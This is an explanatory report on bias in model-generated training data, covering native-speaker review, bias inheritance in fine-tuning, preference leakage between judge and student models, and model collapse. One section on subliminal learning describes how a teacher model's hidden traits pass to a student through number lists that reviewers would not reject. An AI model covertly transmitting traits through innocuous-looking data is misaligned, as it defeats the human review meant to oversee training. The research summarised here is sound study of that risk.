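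The content of the questions also differed. Given the concept of *kerupuk*, or crackers, a native speaker might ask about a particular kind, *kerupuk rambak*, while the model generated a question about the main ingredient of crackers in general. Human writers also used words that never appeared in the model's output, such as *cimol*, a street food made from tapioca flour.

Language models generally answered the model-written questions more accurately than the human-written ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, particularly OpenAI's GPT models. A GPT model had written the model-written questions, which may have given GPT models an advantage, but models from other developers also scored higher on them. A test made only of model-written questions could therefore overstate a model's knowledge of a culture.

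The questions written by people were also skewed. Nearly all the writers came from Java and one came from Bali, although Indonesia has more than 700 languages. The questions may therefore include less about life on other islands.

### What newer models do

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but later projects still find cultural errors. For *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), Permadi, Tan and colleagues took questions that Indonesians had written about the customs of 11 provinces and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, replace the name of the province with a clue. In a question about the cloth a woman in North Sumatra buys for her daughter-in-law, for example, the model replaced the province's name with a reference to the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies.

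The researchers checked 3,000 of the 22,164 drafts. About 57% were fine and 8% needed minor improvements. In another 9%, the clue could fit several provinces. The remaining 26% had serious faults, such as a false statement or a clue that gave away the answer.

The error rate depended heavily on the type of clue. When the clue was a comparison, such as a province's rank by area of rice fields, 68% of the drafts had serious faults. The questions still contained the native writers' knowledge of local customs, but the model's additions were often wrong.

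Permadi and colleagues also tested how well newer models answered the finished questions. GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 often identified the right province but chose its best-known custom, even when that custom did not fit the situation. For a casual meal out in Aceh, they chose an elaborate ceremonial curry over everyday grilled meat. For Papua, they answered that people share pigs with relatives and neighbours, but the right answer was that people sell them by the kilogram at the market. These errors resemble the komodo problem, and a model that makes them is likely to draft many examples about ceremonies and few about ordinary life.

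*UPDESH*, the collection of drafts in English and 13 Indian languages, had better results when native speakers rated individual items. Chitale and colleagues collected 26,800 topics from Wikipedia's categories on Indian culture, including festivals, food, architecture and religious practices, and had a model write questions and answers about them. Native speakers of five languages rated 2,000 of the drafts that the model had written rather than translated. Of 10,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, only 27 were zeros.

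This is a good result, but some of the ratings were for faults such as toxic language that were unlikely in drafts about festivals and buildings. The ratings also do not show which customs are missing. Chitale and colleagues warn that Wikipedia may cover urban customs better than those of rural areas and minorities. Every rater can give the top score to an accurate draft about a famous festival even if the dataset hardly mentions village life.

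### What native speakers find when they check

Native speakers can find errors that automatic checks miss, and the results of their checks often vary widely between languages. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) made training data for a Southeast Asian safety filter, a model that detects harmful requests and answers. One of their examples of a harmful request treated all Indonesians as Muslims. The drafts, written by a language model, covered eight countries and 53 cultural topics, with about 870,000 examples in each language.

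Thirty-two native speakers who had grown up in the region each checked 100 examples. They rated 79.5% as high quality. Another 12.3% had the right safety label but weaker writing, and 8.2% were poor in both writing and labels.

Most of the poor examples were in Burmese, where the model sometimes mixed in Thai and English. If the reviewers checked equal numbers in all eight languages, at least a third of the Burmese examples they checked were poor, far above the 8.2% average. They checked only 3,200 of about seven million examples, so they measured the quality of the data but removed very few of the errors.

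NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used language models to translate English tests of subjects such as mathematics and science into Indian languages, score the translations and correct those with low scores. Native speakers then reviewed all the translations that still failed and a random 20% of those that had passed.

The reviewers saw only a fifth of the translations that the automatic check had accepted, and judged 26.9% of those invalid. Most of the invalid translations therefore probably stayed in the tests. About 45% of the translations that the automatic check had rejected needed no changes.

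The share of valid translations ranged from 46.6% in Tamil to 95.9% in Nepali, with Urdu at 49.2%. Some of this variation may come from the reviewers. The Nepali reviewers edited 60% of the translations they reviewed, although they judged nearly all of them valid. They may have fixed many flaws they considered minor, while reviewers in other languages may have treated similar flaws as serious.

The most common errors were English terms left untranslated, mistranslations, and missing or repeated text. Few of these have much to do with culture. Reviewers had to judge whether each translation kept the meaning and purpose of the English original, so a perfect translation of a question about Thanksgiving would pass. To find cultural skew, a project has to ask reviewers a different question, such as whether people in their region would know or care about the subject.

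#### Limits of native speakers' knowledge

Growing up in a country does not make someone an expert on all of its cultures. Permadi and colleagues had three Indonesian graduates answer all their questions without looking anything up. The graduates averaged 70%, while GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 81%.

For Bali, West Java and Central Java, which most Indonesians know well, people averaged 84% and the models 86%. For provinces far from the country's economic and political centres, such as Papua and Aceh, people averaged 65% and the models 77%. The original questions date from 2024, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Even so, a reviewer from Java could easily accept a false draft about Papua or reject a true one. For such drafts, a project needs reviewers from the province, or at least people who will look up what they do not know.

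### Why review cannot restore the balance

Reviewers can correct or reject only what the model has drafted. If the model wrote nothing about a region's farming, reviewers cannot add that subject by accepting and rejecting drafts. They can make the dataset more balanced only by removing examples about other subjects.

Rejection can also increase the skew. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) are about one region. The model knows this region less well, so reviewers reject 40% of the drafts about it and 10% of the others:

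share after review = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.034

The region keeps 30 drafts out of 885, and its share falls from 5% to 3.4%. This happens even if every rejection was correct.

Suppose the region has 20% of the population that the dataset should serve. To reach 20% by discarding drafts, the project could keep only 120 of the 855 about other places. It would throw away 735 good examples and still have only 30 about the region.

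Uneven rejection has had a similar effect. Permadi and colleagues started with equal numbers of drafts for each of their six types of clue. In the final dataset, 9% of the clues were comparisons and 19% were geographical, mainly because the comparisons contained more false statements. Language models did most of this filtering, but human reviewers would have produced the same imbalance if they had rejected the same drafts.

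### What happens when people edit drafts

Reviewers could avoid this loss by repairing drafts instead of rejecting them. In the invented example, the region would then keep its 5%. But a repaired draft may still keep the model's choice of subject and the way the model described the subject.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied a similar effect in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects like their favourite food and festival, either with or without a model's suggestions as they typed. The suggestions favoured American answers, such as pizza and Christmas. They influenced what people wrote about and also drew the Indian participants towards a more American style. The Americans gained more efficiency because they had less to correct.

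The suggestions influenced these participants even though they were writing about their own lives. A reviewer editing a finished draft about an invented person has even less reason to change its point of view. The experiment did not test editing, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

Editing rules also affect how much cultural skew reviewers can remove. WANLI's rule of minimal changes, for example, preserved the model's choice of setting. To reduce the skew, reviewers need permission to change names, places and customs, and even to replace the whole subject. Fixing a draft that needs this much work may take longer than writing a new example.

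A project can check how strongly its drafts influence reviewers by having some native speakers write about the same concepts without seeing the drafts. It can then compare their examples with the edited drafts, as Putri and colleagues did with vocabulary. If the edited drafts repeatedly mention famous dishes and festivals and the independent examples do not, editing has not removed the skew.

### Ways to reduce the skew

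#### Local seed texts

Seed texts in the local language cost little where they already exist, and the ratings of *UPDESH* suggest that drafts based on them can be good. But the drafts have the same gaps as their sources. A small Wikipedia edition, for example, may have many pages about temples but few about everyday meals. Local newspapers, school books or recorded conversations could fill some of these gaps, if the project has permission to use them.

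#### Concepts chosen by people

People can also decide what the drafts should be about. *FairI Tales* (Nawale, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test language models for bias against 85 Indian castes, religions, regional groups and tribes. Annotators from different parts of India and five sociologists drew up more than 1,800 topics, such as who wins a scholarship or who dominates a committee. GPT-4o then drafted scenarios about these topics, and people checked 20,000 of them. The scenarios have blanks for the groups' names, so researchers can insert each group equally often.

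Choosing concepts takes much less work than writing every example and prevents the model from making every question about komodos, but it does not control what the model writes about each concept. Putri and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and the native speakers the same concepts, and the model's questions were still more general than the speakers'.

The choice of categories can also introduce an outsider's view. Branco and colleagues criticise datasets that use the same headings, such as food, history and holidays, for every country. They argue that such headings favour encyclopedic facts over what people regard as their own culture, and lead writers to describe every culture from the same outside point of view. A project could instead ask people from each culture to choose the categories as well as the concepts, but the datasets for different countries would then be harder to compare.

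#### Quotas

A quota sets how many examples the dataset should contain about each group or region. It works best for attributes that a program can set and check, such as the nationality of a person in a biography. Tasawong and colleagues used a flexible version, in which the program prioritized the combinations of country and topic with the fewest examples so far.

A quota should apply to the examples that remain after review. In the invented example, keeping the region at 5% would take 75 drafts instead of 50, because reviewers reject so many of them. Reaching 20% would take about 356 drafts. The extra drafts are easy to generate, but reviewing them may require more people who know the region.

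Quotas do not ensure variety within a group. If the model has learned only a few things about a region, 356 drafts will repeat them more often than 50 did. Quotas therefore work better when combined with local texts or concepts chosen by people.

#### Native speakers as writers

Native speakers can add subjects that the model would never have drafted, and this need not cost more than having them check drafts. Putri and colleagues spent a little over $3,000 on about 3,000 human-written questions, or roughly a dollar each, including checking the questions and having five other people answer each one. Chitale and colleagues paid $2 for each item that native speakers rated. The comparison is rough because the rated texts were often much longer, but for short questions, having a model write the drafts may save little.

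For larger datasets, native speakers could write the examples that the model handles worst, and the model could draft more of the rest. The native speakers' examples could also seed new drafts. Permadi and colleagues turned 1,847 native-written questions into more than 22,000 drafts, but the error rate was high, so people must still check what the model adds.

Writers need to come from different regions and backgrounds, or their own experience will become the new default. Their work and any other local material also need checking. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat examined MILU, a test made largely from questions in Indian examinations, and removed more than 3,500 questions. Most were incomplete and others referred to missing figures or passages, so nobody could have answered them.

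## How biases in the data reach the fine-tuned model

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the text in the training examples becomes more probable. The aim is to minimise:

loss = −average of log p(answer | question) over the training data

If similar questions have different answers in the training data, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer appears. The model therefore tends to reproduce any label, topic or phrase that the data repeats, even if nobody intended it to.

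In an invented example, women are 50% of the engineers in a set of human-written biographies but 20% of those in a model's drafts. Women are 47% of the engineers in the training data if drafts make up a tenth of it, and they are 35% if drafts make up half. A model that learned this data perfectly would write biographies with the same share of women among engineers. Fine-tuning is usually too short for that, so the share also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

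Wrong labels do the most damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose 8% of the labels in a set of posts are wrong. If the errors are random, the right label is still the most common one for every kind of post, and a model can learn it. If all the errors fall on posts in a dialect that makes up a tenth of the data, 80% of the labels on those posts are wrong. The model will learn to mislabel posts in that dialect, even though the overall error rate is still 8%.

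### An experiment on bias inheritance

Bias inheritance is the passing of biases from model-generated data to a model fine-tuned on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, studied it by mixing real and generated examples in different proportions:

bias ratio = generated examples / all training examples

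They set this ratio at 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced the generated examples and was then trained on the mix.

The training data for gender bias had 3,600 examples. The real examples were biographies of people in six professions, including nurse and software engineer, with equal numbers of men and women. The training data for cultural bias had 2,833 examples, and the real ones were survey questions with answers from people in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures.

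The researchers used six kinds of prompt to produce biased examples. The prompts either described one person (contextual bias) or compared two (contrastive bias), and they gave the person's identity in three ways:

| Identity in the prompt | One person | Two people compared |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | A female professor | A man and a woman in the same job |
| Several traits | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture | Two people who differ in age, gender and culture |
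| Only a name | João | João and María |

When a prompt compared two people, the model had to write about "the outstanding one" or say which of them would agree more with a statement. For gender, a seventh, neutral prompt asked for a biography of, for example, a nurse.

#### Results for gender

The fine-tuned models had to identify people's professions from 1,800 biographies. Adding generated data made them more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's, at every ratio and for every kind of bias. Prompts that compared two people generally did more harm than prompts about one person.

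The models also recommended salaries for people in the biographies. These rose for both sexes after fine-tuning on generated data, but for nearly all kinds of bias they rose more for men. In a hiring test, the models chose between eight equally qualified candidates, a man and a woman from each culture, given only their names. They chose Spanish men more often and Arabic candidates less often than before fine-tuning. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in this test, so generated data can introduce bias even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

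With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, yet accuracy on women's biographies still fell. The content of the drafts about women may have mattered more than their number.

#### Results for culture

On cultural tasks, the effect depended on how closely the task was related to the bias. Li and colleagues classed detecting spam, vulgarity, hate speech and offensive language as indirectly related. Performance on these tasks generally improved when 10 or 20% of the data was generated, and for Spanish even at 50%. The extra variety may have helped the models generalise.

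Performance on directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose. Measuring only average performance across all tasks could miss this loss.

The researchers also had the models write stories about characters with names from each culture. The share of negative adjectives fell for Spanish names after fine-tuning on generated data, but rose noticeably for Arabic names when 20 or 50% of the data was generated.

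#### Repeated rounds and other models

In another experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating data and fine-tuning several times, using the neutral prompt and a ratio of 50%. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, so the gap grew with each round. Men's early advantage in how accurately their professions were identified did not last, because accuracy eventually fell for both sexes.

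The direction of the bias varied between models. Four Qwen models of different sizes favoured men more after fine-tuning, as Llama did, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A DeepSeek model and GPT-4o-mini shifted in favour of women. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, and suggest that its earlier training in fairness made it favour women when it was fine-tuned on biased data. A project therefore can't assume that its model will shift in the same direction as the one in a published experiment.

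#### Three remedies

The researchers tried three ways to reduce inheritance:

- **A warning.** They put a sentence before each generated example saying that it might contain bias. This worked best for identifying professions and less well for subtle cultural questions.
- **Masking.** They replaced names and words for cultures with a blank, and "he" or "she" with "they". This helped most when only 5% of the data was generated, but it left biases that did not depend on particular words.
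- **A change to the training loss.** They added a penalty for differences between the model's internal representations of real and generated text. This worked best for salary recommendations and also helped in hiring when the share of generated data was low.

No remedy worked for every task and kind of bias. None worked well for directly related cultural tasks when the biased prompts had named a single culture.

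The experiment shows that biases can pass into a fine-tuned model, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary projects. The researchers deliberately asked for bias in every prompt except the neutral one, and no person checked the generated data. Because the dataset size was fixed, raising the ratio also left fewer real examples, which could explain part of the losses.

### Patterns that no single item shows

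Reviewers rarely notice a shift in frequency, such as cultural skew, and counting may not reveal it in a small sample. Suppose 55% of a dataset's biographies are about men and the target is 50%. In a random sample of 100, the standard error is five percentage points, so finding 55 biographies of men could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error requires a sample of about 400.

A program can find some of these patterns. Tasawong and colleagues, who made the Southeast Asian safety filter, point out that safe requests in generated safety data are often phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands. A filter trained on such data could learn to block commands. The team removed the examples that a simple classifier could label confidently from their words alone, ignoring word order. This cut the data from one million examples per language to 870,000.

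#### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

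A reviewer would have no reason to reject a list of numbers. One hypothesis is that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making certain numbers more likely also makes a word such as "cat" more likely. These links would differ between models, which would fit the condition in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) that teacher and student must share a base model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

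Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additions. The rank of these additions limits how complex a change they can make. In one experiment, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. After fine-tuning, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

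The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. When the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. Testing a model with a different system prompt from the one used in training can therefore miss an inherited trait.

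Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss the effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, fine-tuned students on data from teachers with favourite colours, animals or cities. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite. Related traits spread through maths solutions and code as well as through numbers.

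Nief's group found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Zhao and Zhong found that traits spread to related traits in that model too. They measured changes in the probability of each answer, which can reveal shifts too small to change the model's usual answer. Each of their student models started from the same model as its teacher, so the risk is clearest for projects that fine-tune a model on its own drafts, as in the Llama experiments on bias inheritance.

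#### Preference leakage

Projects often use a language model to judge a fine-tuned model's answers. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data, the fine-tuned model gets an unfair advantage, called preference leakage.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. These students then competed in pairs on two sets of 500 and 805 questions, with the large models as judges. For each student, the researchers compared the win rate from its own teacher with the average of the win rates from both teachers:

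advantage = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The preference leakage score is the average of the two students' advantages. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, the average win rate is 50% and the score is 10 / 50 = 20%. The actual scores were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
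| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero does not prove that the judges are fair, because GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences and favour each other's student models as much as their own.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when other models from the same series replaced the teachers as judges, and to 2.8% with models from older series. The score also rose with the share of generated data in the training mix, with no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

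The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% when the large models only chose the better of two answers and the students learned from those choices.

The judges seem to favour their students' answers without recognising them, since their accuracy at identifying those answers was close to chance. But a small classifier could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had evidently picked up their teachers' habits. In a separate test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was weakest for mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

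Using a judge from another model family avoids the most direct form of leakage. For example, *AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write lessons in ten African languages and GPT-5.2 to judge the models trained on those lessons. Human judgements are still needed to detect biases that different model families share, and they can also help to correct a judge. In one test by Li, Sun and colleagues, adjusting a judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced its bias, measured against human judgements, from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

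### Model collapse and the value of original data

Biases can build up when each model learns from the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme form of this called model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and the output eventually barely resembles the original data.

Researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of real text and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next copy of the model on that dataset, then repeated the process. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Later copies predicted the real text less well and made errors that the original model would hardly ever have made. Given a passage about English church towers, a model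 one round after the first wrote about "St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires".

Chance alone can make rare content disappear:

chance that a subject is missing = (1 − its share of the text)^(number of texts)

If a custom appears in one text in 1,000 and a model generates 1,000 texts, the chance that none of them mentions it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a later model that learns only from those texts cannot recover the custom. Customs that are already rare because of cultural skew are therefore the most likely to disappear.

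When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance got only slightly worse. They also trained this version for ten epochs instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data usually joins old data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers kept all the earlier stories too. For a model that generated pictures of faces, keeping the earlier data only slowed the decline.

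A simple mathematical model explains the difference. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If data accumulates, each round has less influence, and the total stays below a fixed limit:

replacing: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = number of rounds

accumulating: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

Keeping the original data protected the later models in this experiment, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, wrote the original stories.

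Later work shows that generated data can harm a model without making it collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that generated data can stop a model from improving even if it makes up only 0.1% of the total. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because the model's error can stay below a limit and still stop shrinking.

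The harm may also differ between skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on an accumulated set of generated maths problems. The model got better at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at some it was weak at, such as algebra. When they instead generated problems that targeted a model's weaknesses, a small Qwen model averaged 72.9% on four tests, compared with 71.9% after training on human data.

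*Position* (2026) argues that languages with little data face a greater risk, because generated text can more easily outnumber the real text. Filters meant to remove generated text may also remove unusual but authentic language.

### Models trained on checked and unchecked drafts

Checking can also prevent collapse, but it can pass on the checker's bias. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a simple statistical model that repeatedly learns from its own output. A checker, either a person or a better model, accepts only examples close to its own estimate of the truth. At first this can improve the model by removing large random errors, but after many rounds the model converges on the checker's estimate, including any mistakes in it. Stricter checking changes only how quickly this happens. More rounds of review will therefore not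 remove a bias that a project's reviewers share.

The most direct way to measure the value of human checking is to train one model on a set of drafts and another on the same drafts after review, but few experiments do this. Large projects often have people check only a sample and then train on everything, as Tasawong and colleagues did. Belay and colleagues had native speakers check 100 examples per language and trained on tens of thousands.

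*LLM4Sweat* (Lin and Wei-Kocsis, 2025) comes close to testing how human review affects a fine-tuned model, but it provides almost no evidence on the question. It trained two small Llama models to answer questions about excessive sweating. Adding 40 "expert-validated" answers to 180 drafts raised accuracy from 81% to 88% for one model and from 83% to 90% for the other, gains of only five and six questions out of 80. However, a language model played the experts. The models with validated answers also had more training data, and GPT-5 had written the original drafts from the test material.

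Automatic checks have had mixed results. In *$S^3$-R1* (2026), a model trained to search for answers did worse when its generated training questions had not been checked for errors. But for turning questions into database queries, *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (2024) found no significant gain from keeping only drafts that matched known correct answers. The rejected drafts may still have been useful, and removing them may have made the data less varied.

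*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) found that strict automatic tests rejected useful drafts of computer code, and that relaxing the tests improved the trained models by 2 to 4 percentage points. Human reviewers also reject good drafts, which could weaken trained models in the same way.

A project may get more from its reviewers by having some of them write examples. In experiments on fact-checking and question answering, *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that models improved when people wrote just 2.5% of the training data and the rest was generated. Adding 200 human-written examples could help as much as adding about 2,000 generated ones. *Under the Surface* (2024) found that Llama 2 did better after training on 10,000 human-written instructions than on 10,000 generated ones. The generated examples in both studies came from older models, so the difference may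 be smaller now.

### Testing a model for inherited bias

To find out what its drafts have done to a model, a project can fine-tune several copies of the same base model on different data and give them all the same tests:

| Training data | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | The starting point |
| The same examples plus unchecked drafts | The effect of adding drafts |
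| The same examples plus checked drafts | The effect of review |
| The same examples plus more human-written ones | The effect of having more data |

The three larger sets should be the same size. If reviewers discard 30% of the drafts, the project should also remove a random 30% of the unchecked drafts. Otherwise, it cannot separate the effect of review from the effect of having less data. Testing several proportions of drafts, as in the bias inheritance experiment, can show whether a bias grows with the proportion.

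The project should repeat each comparison with newly generated drafts, because Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning varied more between sets of generated data than between training runs on the same set.

Results need to be separate for each group, because a gain for one can hide a loss for another. Each group also has to be large enough that a small change can be told apart from chance. The test of professions included 900 biographies of women. If a model gets 80% of them right, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of one point could easily be chance. For questions about hiring or salaries, the project can change only the name in the text, so that any consistent difference in the answers comes from the name.

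The tests should include tasks that were not in the training data, since fine-tuning on biographies also changed salary recommendations. They should also use both the system prompt from training and the one users will get, in case a trait appears under only one of them.

People should write the test questions and answers without seeing the drafts or the model's suggestions. If the test comes from the same drafts as the training data, it has the same skew, and a model can score well by repeating it. Test labels made with a model's suggestions cause a similar problem, which inflated GPT-4's scores on the New York conversations. For open-ended answers, people should compare the models' outputs without knowing which model wrote which. If they can judge only some of the answers, a model from an unrelated family can judge the rest, and the project can check that model for bias against the human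 judgements.
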